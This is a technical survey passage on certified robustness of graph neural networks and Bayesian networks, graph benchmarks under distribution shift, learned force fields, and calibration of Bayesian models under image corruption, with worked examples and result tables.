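Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) showed in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that the alternative of flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with a small probability fails because real graphs have so few edges. On a version of Cora-ML with 2,810 nodes, a flip probability of 1% adds about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, while the average node has six real ones. A lower probability preserves the graph but weakens the certificate.

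Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used two probabilities, p₋ for deleting an existing edge and p₊ for adding a missing one. In one experiment they set p₋ to 40% and p₊ to 0.002%. On the 2,810-node graph, this p₊ would add only about 160 edges.

The proof is simplest when the noise only deletes edges. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with 80% probability, and a node receives the same class in 95% of the noisy graphs.

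If the attacker adds two edges, the noise removes both with probability 0.8², or 64%. When it does, the remaining graph has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the clean graph, so the class keeps at least 64% of its original 95% of the votes, or 61%. With three added edges, the guaranteed share falls to 49%, short of a majority, so the certificate covers two additions.

If the attacker instead deletes ten edges, the attacked graph produces only noisy copies without those edges. The noise removes the same ten from 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of the clean graph's noisy copies. In the worst case, all the wrong votes, 5% of the total, come from these copies and make up 47% of their votes. The class still has a majority, but eleven deletions could remove it. The same votes therefore certify ten deletions but only two additions.

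When the noise also adds edges, the proof again depends only on the entries that the attacker changed, because the noise affects all the others identically in both graphs. For r changed entries, there are r + 1 cases to compare, one for each number of those entries that the noise might flip. An earlier method needed up to about n⁴ cases for a graph of n nodes. Certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes with a million noisy samples, and the certificates held with 99% confidence.

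The method also works for binary features, such as the words in a document. The table shows the average number of feature changes certified for a GCN on Cora-ML, counting deletions and additions separately:

| Chance of adding a word | Chance of deleting a word | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
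| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Robustness was harder to certify against changes to edges than against changes to features, and hardest against added edges. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three graph networks they tested was really robust, especially to changed edges. They still consider deletion certificates useful when an attacker may already have added edges, because deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, and the certificate proves that the network would make the same prediction on it.

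*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) still described these certificates as the state of the art for changes to a GNN's edges and features. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) builds on them by adding noise only to randomly selected nodes, which suits cases where an attacker controls just a few nodes.

### Bounds on features and edges

A certificate can also be obtained without sampling, by calculating how far any allowed change could lower a prediction's margin. If the margin over every other class stays positive, the prediction cannot change.

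Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this for binary node features. Finding the true minimum is too hard, partly because the function between the layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, bends at zero. They relaxed the problem by allowing a range of outputs when the input to this function could be either negative or positive. Suppose the allowed changes can move the input anywhere between −1 and 3. A straight line joining the function's values at those two ends has a height of 1.5 at an input of 1, so the relaxed problem allows any output from 1, the real value, to 1.5. They also let the features take any value between 0 and 1.

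The relaxed problem is linear, so a computer can quickly bound its minimum. Since the relaxed attacker can do everything the real one can, a positive margin in the relaxed problem proves that the real prediction is safe.

Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker change 12 features in total across the target and its neighbourhood, and at most 1% of the feature entries of any one node. They also trained GCNs to keep the certified margin above a chosen value, for unlabelled as well as labelled nodes. These are the shares of nodes certified at that budget, with accuracy on the unlabelled nodes:

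| Graph | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The certified shares include wrong predictions as well as correct ones. On Cora-ML, robust training certified 91% of nodes, but the network classified only about 85% of all nodes correctly, so some certified predictions must be wrong. Image researchers usually report certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions.

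The bounds were fairly tight. The same calculation also produces potentially damaging changes, which Zügner and Günnemann tested on the real network. When the network had ordinary training, they found successful attacks on about two thirds of Citeseer's nodes at a budget of 12. At every budget and on all three graphs, at most 30% of nodes had neither a certificate nor a known attack.

A changed edge is harder to handle because it alters how the network combines features. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) uses a model in which this effect is simple. A small network first scores each node from its own features, and each node's final score is an average of these scores, weighted by personalised PageRank. A random walk starts at the node being classified, follows edges and occasionally jumps back to it, and each node's weight is the share of time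 the walk spends there.

Suppose the walk spends 60% of its time at nodes where biology scores 2 points above physics, and 40% at nodes where physics scores 1 point above biology. The margin for biology is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.8. If the attacker changes edges so that the shares become 30% and 70%, the margin falls to −0.1 and the prediction changes from biology to physics.

The attacker therefore tries to redirect the walk. Bojchevski and Günnemann's algorithm starts from any choice of edges and calculates how much each edge flip would help the attacker. It then makes the most damaging flips that each node's budget allows, and repeats until nothing changes. The result is exact, so it either certifies a node or produces a successful attack. With K classes, K × K runs are enough for all the nodes in the graph.

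The exact result requires a separate budget for every node and no limit on the total. Adding a total limit makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, and Bojchevski and Günnemann used a relaxation instead. Their certificates also cover only models based on PageRank and similar schemes, whereas smoothing works with any GNN.

### Collective certificates

Certificates for single nodes underestimate the robustness of a whole graph, because each is computed as if the attacker could choose a different set of changes for each node, when all the nodes share one altered graph. Suppose an attacker can flip five edges, changing any node's prediction takes three flips, and 100 nodes lie too far apart for one flip to affect two of them. No node can be certified against five flips. But the attacker can change only one of the 100 predictions, since changing two would take six flips,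 so the other 99 are safe.

A collective certificate proves how many predictions must survive the same attack. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) combines single-node certificates with the fact that a change affects only nearby nodes. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351. The collective figure is useful for estimating overall accuracy but not for deciding whether to trust one prediction, because it doesn't identify which nodes are safe. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) instead derives collective robustness using abstract interpretation, which tracks the set of values each layer could produce.

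### Certificates against poisoning

All these proofs assume the trained weights are fixed. A certificate against poisoning must also cover every network that training on altered data could produce, and the weights depend on the data through thousands of training steps.

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) avoided following those steps by using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. In this description, training amounts to solving a simpler problem whose solution satisfies a known set of equations. They combined these equations with the attacker's budget for changing node features in one optimisation problem, a mixed-integer linear programme. The certificates show whether any poisoning within the budget could change a test prediction.

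In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to attackers who change training labels. They obtained exact certificates for single nodes and for many nodes together. Both sets of guarantees hold for the wide-network description, so they are only approximate for a network of ordinary width. Large graphs are also difficult, because mixed-integer programmes can become very slow to solve as the number of variables grows.

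### Probabilistic robustness of Bayesian networks

An altered image may fool some of the networks sampled from a BNN but not others. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined a measure based on this fact. For a test image and a bounded set T of altered versions, they consider the probability

P(some x in T changes the prediction of f_w)

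where f_w is the network with weights w drawn from the posterior. If this probability is at most 5%, the BNN is robust on that image with a probability of at least 95%.

Cardelli and colleagues defined a changed prediction in two ways. In the first, the class probabilities shift by more than a chosen amount. In the second, the class changes, where the class is drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. Under the second definition, an image whose predicted probabilities are spread across several classes gets a low robustness score even if an attacker can do little to change them.

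To estimate the probability, they repeatedly drew weights from the posterior and applied an existing verification method to each resulting ordinary network. At most 292 draws were needed to estimate it to within 7.5 percentage points with 92.5% confidence. Fewer than 200 were enough when the probability was clearly below 10% or above 90%. The guarantee applies to the approximate posterior from which the weights are drawn.

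The formal verification experiments were very small, using a network with one layer of 512 hidden units to distinguish only the MNIST digits 1 and 7. The verification method was too slow for whole images, so Cardelli and colleagues allowed changes only within a small marked region of each of two images. Networks trained with Monte Carlo dropout behaved almost like a single network, and their estimated robustness dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 as the allowed change grew, whereas the estimate for networks trained with HMC declined gradually.

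They also tested a network on all ten digits and a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights on two classes of German traffic signs. In these tests, they attacked each sampled network separately with FGSM and PGD instead of using formal verification. The results measure resistance to those attacks and are not certificates.

Even with full verification, probabilistic robustness does not guarantee that the BNN's averaged prediction is robust. Suppose there are two classes and ten equally probable networks. On one altered image, nine networks give the correct class a probability of 51%, and the tenth gives it 5%. If no other image in the set changes any network's predicted class, probabilistic robustness is 90%. Yet the average probability of the correct class on that image is 46%, so the BNN misclassifies it.

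A BNN can also have zero probabilistic robustness and still classify every image correctly. This happens if each of the ten networks is fooled by a different image, but the other nine give the correct class 90% on that image. Even if the fooled network gives it only 10%, the average is 82%.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes probabilistic robustness from decision robustness, which is a guarantee for the BNN's final decision, and gives methods for bounding both. Decision robustness is the relevant guarantee for a user who acts on the averaged prediction.

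### Changes outside the guarantees

Each certificate leaves a different set of changes uncovered:

| Certificate | Covered | Examples not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | Small L2 changes to an image | Rotation, large changes in brightness |
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | Edges or binary features added and deleted after training | New nodes, poisoned training data |
| Convex relaxation of a GCN | Binary features changed after training | Changed edges |
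| PageRank certificate | Edges changed after training | Changed features, standard GCNs |
| Tangent-kernel certificates | Features or labels changed before training | Changed edges |
| Probabilistic robustness | Inputs in a chosen set, for each sampled network | The averaged prediction |

Even two guarantees for the same image can differ greatly in strength. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker with the usual L∞ limit of 4/255 can change it by up to about 6.1 in L2 distance. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety against L∞ changes of only about a third of one brightness level. The 71% certified accuracy at that radius is therefore not a lower bound for the ImageNet scores on RobustBench.

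The same arithmetic limits what smoothing can guarantee under distribution shift. Brightening every pixel by four levels out of 255 is hardly visible, but it produces an L2 change of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results.

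## Graph networks under distribution shift

Every attack and certificate described so far assumes a limit on how much the input changes, but distribution shift has no such limit. For example, a network trained on papers from before 2010 may have to classify papers from 2017, when the topics, vocabulary and citation habits are all different.

### What can change in a graph

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish covariate shift from concept shift in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph networks under distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, as when a network trained on small molecules is applied to much larger ones that obey the same chemistry. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, the word "transformer" in an abstract once suggested electrical engineering but now more often suggests machine learning.

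Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C alter only pixel values. A graph network's input includes links and the number of nodes as well as features, and any of these can shift. Several often shift together over time. *Simple yet Effective Node Property Prediction on Edge Streams under Distribution Shifts* (2025) lists changes in nodes' communities, degrees, and labels or features. It gives the example of an employee who stops collaborating with one department and starts working with another.

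Homophily can also change while each node's own features look the same as before. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, and each node has one noisy feature. The feature averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only the node's own feature is right 84% of the time. Now suppose every node has four neighbours, and a network predicts the class from the mean of the node's feature and its neighbours' features:

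| Neighbours in the node's own class | Average result for a class A node | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.6 | 91% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 1 of 4 | −0.2 | 33% |
| 0 of 4 | −0.6 | 9% |

When nodes in the training graph have three neighbours of their own class, averaging over neighbours raises accuracy from 84% to 91%. The same network's accuracy falls to 33%, worse than guessing, on a new graph where nodes have only one such neighbour. The classes, the features within each class and the number of links per node are the same in both graphs.

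Accuracy falls because weights that suit one graph are used on another where links mean something different, not because low homophily is harmful in itself. A network trained on the new graph could subtract the neighbours' features from the node's own and again be 91% accurate.

### How researchers build the tests

A random split puts similar examples in the training and test sets, so it hides most distribution shifts. Researchers instead split the data by some property and test on values that are rare or absent in training.

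Molecules are usually split by their Bemis-Murcko scaffold, the core that remains after removing the side chains. Aspirin and toluene share a scaffold, a single benzene ring, while naphthalene's has two fused rings. A scaffold split keeps all molecules with the same core together, so the network can't do well by recognising close relatives of its training molecules. DrugOOD, a benchmark for drug discovery, also splits molecules by size and by assay, the laboratory test that produced the measurement. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) uses ReactionOOD, which covers chemical reactions and includes shifts in structure, conditions and mechanism.

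GOOD splits citation graphs by publication year or degree, video-game streamers by language, and web pages by the university that hosts them.

Gui and colleagues built covariate shift and concept shift from the same property, which lets them compare the two. One of their datasets turns handwritten digits into graphs of coloured patches. In the covariate version, the training digits come in five colours, and the test digits have a colour absent from training. In the concept version, each of ten colours usually goes with one digit during training but is unrelated to the digit in the test, so a network that has learned to classify digits by colour instead of shape will fail.

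*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD can properly separate the two shifts only on synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features. The paper's own splits don't separate the shifts, so they work on any graph without altering the data.

### The gaps that GOOD measured

GOOD has 11 datasets and 17 combinations of dataset and property. Each combination has a covariate split, a concept split and a split without shift, for a total of 51 splits. The table shows how models with ordinary training score on familiar and shifted test data. The HIV scores are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 50, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

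| Data and property | Covariate, familiar | Covariate, shifted | Concept, familiar | Concept, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drug molecules, scaffold | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| HIV drug molecules, size | 83.7 | 59.9 | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| Computer science papers, year | 72.7 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 67.3 |
| Computer science papers, degree | 77.5 | 58.9 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| Handwritten digits, colour | 78.0 | 28.6 | 90.0 | 42.9 |

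To get these scores, Gui and colleagues used a validation set of shifted data, which a real user may not have, to decide which version of each trained network to keep. When they used unshifted data instead, the score for HIV molecules under concept shift in size fell from 63.3 to 44.8, which is worse than guessing.

They also tested nine methods designed for shifted data, four of them specifically for graphs. Most did about as well as ordinary training. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group of training data, had the best result on eight of the 34 shifted splits. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between groups, was best on seven. With eight or nine methods compared on each split, each would be best on about four splits by chance.

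The gains were usually small. VREx raised the score on unfamiliar scaffolds from 69.6 to 70.8, and the best method for the concept shift by year added only 0.1 points. A few were much larger. EERM, a method for node classification, raised accuracy from 14.3% to 24.6% on web pages from unfamiliar universities, but it ran out of memory on the graph of computer science papers.

### Searching for a stable part of the graph

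Many of the methods designed for graphs rely on invariance. They try to find patterns that predict the label equally well in every environment, such as every scaffold or every year. DIR, one of the methods in GOOD, looks for such patterns in a part of each graph. In outline, it works like this:

1. One network scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the candidate stable part. The other edges form the remainder.
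2. A second network converts each of the two parts into a row of numbers.
3. The training program combines each stable part with remainders from other graphs, and predicts the label of the graph that supplied the stable part.
4. Training lowers the average loss over these combinations, plus a multiple of its variance.

GOOD includes a synthetic dataset that suits DIR. Each graph joins a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) to a larger base such as a wheel or a ladder, and only the motif determines the label. Suppose DIR keeps the house and swaps the bases. The loss might be 0.2 with every base, so its variance is zero. If DIR keeps the wheel by mistake, it swaps the motifs instead. The loss might then be 0.1 with another house, 0.9 with a cycle and 0.8 with a crane, which gives an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.13. Training should therefore favour keeping the house.

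*A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) states that such methods assume each graph divides into a part with a stable relation to the label and a part whose relation may change. This is plausible when one chemical group makes a molecule toxic, but less so for properties that depend on the whole molecule, such as boiling point. In the homophily example, no choice of neighbours would have a stable relation to the label, because the meaning of a link changes.

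DIR did badly even where the assumption holds by construction. On motifs attached to unfamiliar bases, it was 61.5% accurate, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training. Under concept shift, DIR reached 72.1% and ordinary training 81.4%. When HIV molecules shifted in size, DIR raised the score from 63.3 to 72.6 under concept shift but lowered it from 59.9 to 57.1 under covariate shift. Gui and colleagues explain that DIR recombines parts it already has, which weakens false associations but creates no new kinds of graph.

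Invariance is even harder to apply when the task is to label nodes in a single graph, because there is no obvious set of environments to compare. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) reports that VREx and IRM, another standard method, brought little or no improvement over ordinary training on such tasks, with both real and synthetic data. The paper also proves that both methods can work on data without links. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) reports that researchers generally consider invariant learning difficult to apply directly to graphs, and links this to the difficulty of modelling environments.

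Changing the architecture may be more useful. *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (2024) compared well-known designs and found that attention over a node's neighbours helped under shift. So did a decoupled design, which processes each node's features separately from spreading them along the edges.

### Newer benchmarks

GOOD and DrugOOD are still widely used, and *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) relies on both. Newer benchmarks cover more realistic data and a wider range of models.

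*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) collects 14 datasets from industrial applications such as shops, social networks and fraud detection. Most of the datasets have both a random split and a split by time, with the same proportions of training and test nodes, so the effect of time isn't confused with the amount of training data. A third test also splits the nodes by time, but leaves the later ones out of the graph during training. The table compares a GCN with a graph transformer that attends only to each node's neighbours. The first two tasks in the table use accuracy and the third uses average precision, which is high when a model ranks the banned workers above the others.

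| Task | Network | Random split | Later nodes | Later nodes, absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a product | GCN | 73.4 | 56.9 | 47.1 |
| Category of a product | Transformer | 79.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| Home region of a user | GCN | 35.1 | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Home region of a user | Transformer | 50.1 | 25.1 | 17.2 |
| Banned online workers | GCN | 60.5 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Banned online workers | Transformer | 60.3 | 34.2 | 22.9 |

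These drops are far larger than the 1.6 points that GOOD measured for its covariate shift by year. However, the drop for banned workers is partly due to the use of average precision, which tends to fall when positive cases are rarer. Banned workers make up 22% of the random test nodes but only 9% of the later ones. Some scores rose. On a graph of devices, the GCN predicted how often users click on advertisements slightly better for later nodes than for random ones.

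Shift can also remove a graph network's advantage over a simpler model. Bazhenov and colleagues gave a set of decision trees each node's features along with the mean, minimum and maximum of its neighbours' features. On product categories, the GCN beat the trees by 73.4% to 67.1% with a random split. When the later nodes were left out of training, the trees slightly outperformed the GCN, by 47.5% to 47.1%.

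*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods, including five recent graph foundation models, most of which learn from several graphs before adapting to a new one. When trained on papers published up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 or later, even the most stable method lost 9.6 points. No method was the most stable under every shift. GraphMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden features, had the smallest average drop for low-degree nodes, and the foundation model OFA had the smallest drop over time.

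A model whose score drops less under distribution shift can still perform worse than one whose score drops more. In identifying molecules that inhibit an enzyme, the score of GraphSAGE, a standard GNN, fell least between random and scaffold splits, from 66.7 to 56.9. OFA fell further, from 84.0 to 66.6, but still scored almost ten points higher than GraphSAGE on unfamiliar scaffolds. The GCN scored only 52.1 on them, where guessing scores 50.

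### Force fields for unfamiliar molecules

Chemists use force fields to simulate how atoms move. A learned force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. Most learned force fields are graph networks in which atoms are nodes and an edge joins any two atoms within a fixed distance. They are meant for simulating molecules for which nobody has done the quantum-mechanical calculation, so distribution shift is part of their normal use.

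Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, examined four of the largest openly available models. They counted a structure as unfamiliar if its size, forces or pattern of connections lay more than one standard deviation from the training average. Force errors on such structures were two to ten times larger. Errors were also larger for molecules that were smaller or had weaker forces than those in training, so the difficulty of extreme cases doesn't fully explain the problem.

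Two attempted remedies need no quantum-mechanical results for the new molecule. The first changes the distance within which atoms share an edge. For each molecule, it tests ten distances and keeps the one that makes the graph's connections most similar to those in training. The second, test-time training, uses a force field that takes less compute but is less accurate. The network first learns to reproduce this force field's predictions, then learns the accurate forces using the same internal features. For a new molecule, it adjusts those features by training on the less accurate force field's predictions for that molecule.

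On 10,000 new molecules, the first remedy lowered one model's average force error only from 26.8 to 26.0 millielectronvolts per ångström. Test-time training lowered another model's error from 22.9 to 19.9, closing about 30% of the gap to its error of 12.9 on familiar molecules. It also cut the new data needed to close the gap completely from half of the available set to 5%.

Larger training sets have since made many molecules more familiar to force fields. *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) describes OMol25, a set of more than 101 million calculations covering 83 elements. UMA, a family of large force fields, was trained on it. *DPA4* (2026) reports errors for the largest UMA model of 1.14 kilocalories per mole for energy and about 6 millielectronvolts per ångström for forces on chemical compositions held out from OMol25. This force error is well below those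 in Kreiman and Krishnapriyan's tests, but the test molecules were different. A new force field in the same paper matched the smaller UMA model's energy error of 1.45 kilocalories per mole with 29 times fewer parameters.

A more controlled test gives less reason for confidence. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) includes a task that trains models on molecules with a carboxyl group, which combines a carbonyl and a hydroxyl group, and tests them on aldehydes and alcohols, which contain these two groups separately. Force errors rose about tenfold on the test molecules for most architectures, and more than a hundredfold for one. A small UMA model had almost the same error on both sets, but its error on familiar molecules was already relatively high. It was also pretrained on a vast range of molecules, so the test groups were probably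 not new to it.

Broad training helps with some chemical tasks more than others. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 150 combinations of models and molecular property prediction tasks, and found that current chemical foundation models did not extrapolate strongly. Models with more built-in assumptions could do well when the property was simple and specific.

### Whether gains carry over between shift and attack

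Researchers working on adversarial robustness and on distribution shift have borrowed each other's methods. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) treats attacked graphs as samples from another distribution, and describes IDEA, a defence designed to find features whose relation to the label stays the same under different attacks. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes GNN-DRO, which trains against the most damaging distribution within a set distance of the training data. This resembles adversarial training, but the limit is on changes to the whole distribution instead of changes to a single graph.

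A network made robust to one problem may not resist the other, even when the same method is used against both. In the homophily example, a defence that drops dissimilar neighbours, such as Jaccard-GCN, should also limit the harm when fewer links join nodes of the same class, but it offers no obvious help with a new scaffold or a larger molecule. Some researchers use separate methods for the two problems. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) constrains a network's weights to resist attacks on features, and generates extra training graphs to improve performance on unfamiliar ones.

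Robustness to random damage is a poor predictor of robustness to attack. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, deleting half of all edges at random lowered the average accuracy of a standard graph network by only 1.5 points. In the earlier attack on Cora-ML, changing a tenth of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 16 points. The difference is large, although the graphs and networks were not the same and the attacker could add edges as well as delete them. Guo and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so their results can't show whether the methods that handle distribution shift best also resist such attacks.

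*Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests the same architectures under both adversarial attack and distribution shift. The task is to count small patterns in a graph, which these networks can do in theory. The attacks make small changes to the edges, while the shifted test graphs are generated with different edge probabilities. The paper argues that a network that had really learned to count should succeed on any distribution, and retrains only the final layers to see whether they cause the poor generalisation. This approach can reveal a weakness common to both settings, but it doesn't measure whether a defence against attacks also reduces errors under shift.

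Some indirect evidence suggests that gains from adversarial training could carry over to distribution shift. GPRGNN, which has a decoupled design, benefited more from adversarial training than a GCN did, and designs of this kind also helped under shift. These results come from separate studies with different graphs and training methods, so the design may help for a different reason in each case.

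## Bayesian networks under distribution shift, on images and on graphs

Most methods for handling distribution shift are meant to preserve accuracy. Researchers hope that a Bayesian network will do this and also become less confident on inputs it is likely to get wrong, because the sampled networks should disagree on them. A model that is only 60% accurate on foggy photographs is still useful if its confidence on them is also about 60%.

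### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. The most common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the number of predictions in the group and N is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs. It has an average confidence of 95% on 60 of them and gets 51 right, which is 85%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 70%, and it gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

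A model can have a low ECE and still make useless predictions. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class 10% for every image has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). The uninformative model scores 0.90, and a perfect one scores 0.

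### Deep ensembles and growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They used a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet.

Besides dropout and variational inference, they tested two methods that they class as non-Bayesian. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by a number T, chosen to give good probabilities on held-out data. A value above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its answers. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks, here ten, trained separately from different random starting weights. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the median corrupted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the test sets exceeded:

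| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Variational, last layer only | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

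Calibration worsened for every method as corruption became more severe, but much less for ensembles, which were also the most accurate on corrupted images. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, although all five must be trained and run.

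The Bayesian methods had mixed results. Dropout improved calibration on both datasets, but its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.733. Variational inference did best on strongly rotated or shifted MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. A Bayesian last layer gave almost no benefit.

### When a better posterior does worse

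Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that networks sampled with HMC did worse under covariate shift than the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution, the single most probable setting of the weights. HMC is the most accurate method available for approximating the posterior, more accurate than dropout or mean-field variational inference. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates the MAP solution.

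In the most striking case, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the HMC network was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on clean images. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network, although the objects were still recognisable.

HMC needs so much computation that Izmailov and colleagues ran most of their own tests on small networks. These are accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST digits:

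| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

With a small convolutional network, HMC also scored nearly 20 points lower than MAP when the test digits came from photographs of house numbers. But a CIFAR-10 network sampled with HMC beat MAP, though not a deep ensemble, on similar photographs from STL-10.

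HMC's calibration degraded less than its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small HMC network was better calibrated than MAP on average. But it was much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble under severe corruption, and it was also worse than MAP for impulse noise and pixelation.

### Weights that the data never test

Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to weights that have no effect on the training data. Some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black (zero) in every training example. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit multiplies every pixel value by a weight and sums the results. A weight on an always-black pixel adds nothing to the sum, so the data provide no information about it, and its posterior is the same as its prior. HMC therefore gives it a random value in each sampled network, whereas the MAP solution sets it to zero, where the prior is highest.

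The difference matters only when those pixels are nonzero. If noise raises 100 of them to 1, and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in most of the experiments, their contributions to a hidden unit in the Bayesian network add up to a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100, or 1, while the shift in the MAP network is zero.

Averaging over many networks does not cancel these shifts the way it would in a linear network, because a hidden unit usually replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a unit whose sum is −0.5 on the clean image outputs zero. The random shifts make that sum positive in about 31% of the sampled networks, which raises the average output to 0.20. This happens in every hidden unit, so later layers receive a distorted signal. Izmailov and colleagues proved, under some further conditions, that when such a pixel becomes bright enough,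 a sampled network's answer depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image.

The problem arises wherever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, and always-black pixels are the simplest case. In the earlier example of two pixels that are always equal, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, so HMC draws the difference from the prior, while MAP sets it to zero. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images only along directions where the training images hardly vary, HMC lost accuracy and MAP was very robust.

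A convolutional filter shares its weights across the image, so a few black pixels at the edge need not matter. A constant relation shared by the small patches that the filter covers does matter, such as neighbouring pixels always being nearly equal. Noise breaks such relations, while moving the whole digit sideways preserves them. This fits the finding that HMC networks were most competitive on rotated, scaled and moved digits.

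Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem on attacks involves the same unconstrained directions, but its cancellation result holds only at the unaltered image. Corruption moves an image much further, to where the sampled networks disagree.

This also helps explain why cruder methods can do better. A deep ensemble averages approximate MAP solutions, each of which sets the unconstrained weights near zero, and dropout starts from a single such solution. Mean-field inference gives each weight its own bell curve, so it can keep the sum of two weights well determined only by making both curves narrow, which also keeps their difference small. This protection fails for always-black pixels, because the curve for each of their weights can match the prior. That may be one reason mean-field inference was less accurate than MAP under Gaussian noise in the table.

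### Changing the prior

If the prior determines these weights, a different prior could keep them small. For the first layer, Izmailov and colleagues proposed EmpCov, a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Where the inputs vary a lot, the weights may too. For two pixels that are always equal and have a variance of 1, the prior variance is 2α + ε in the direction in which both weights rise together, but only ε in the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Computing Σ requires no labels.

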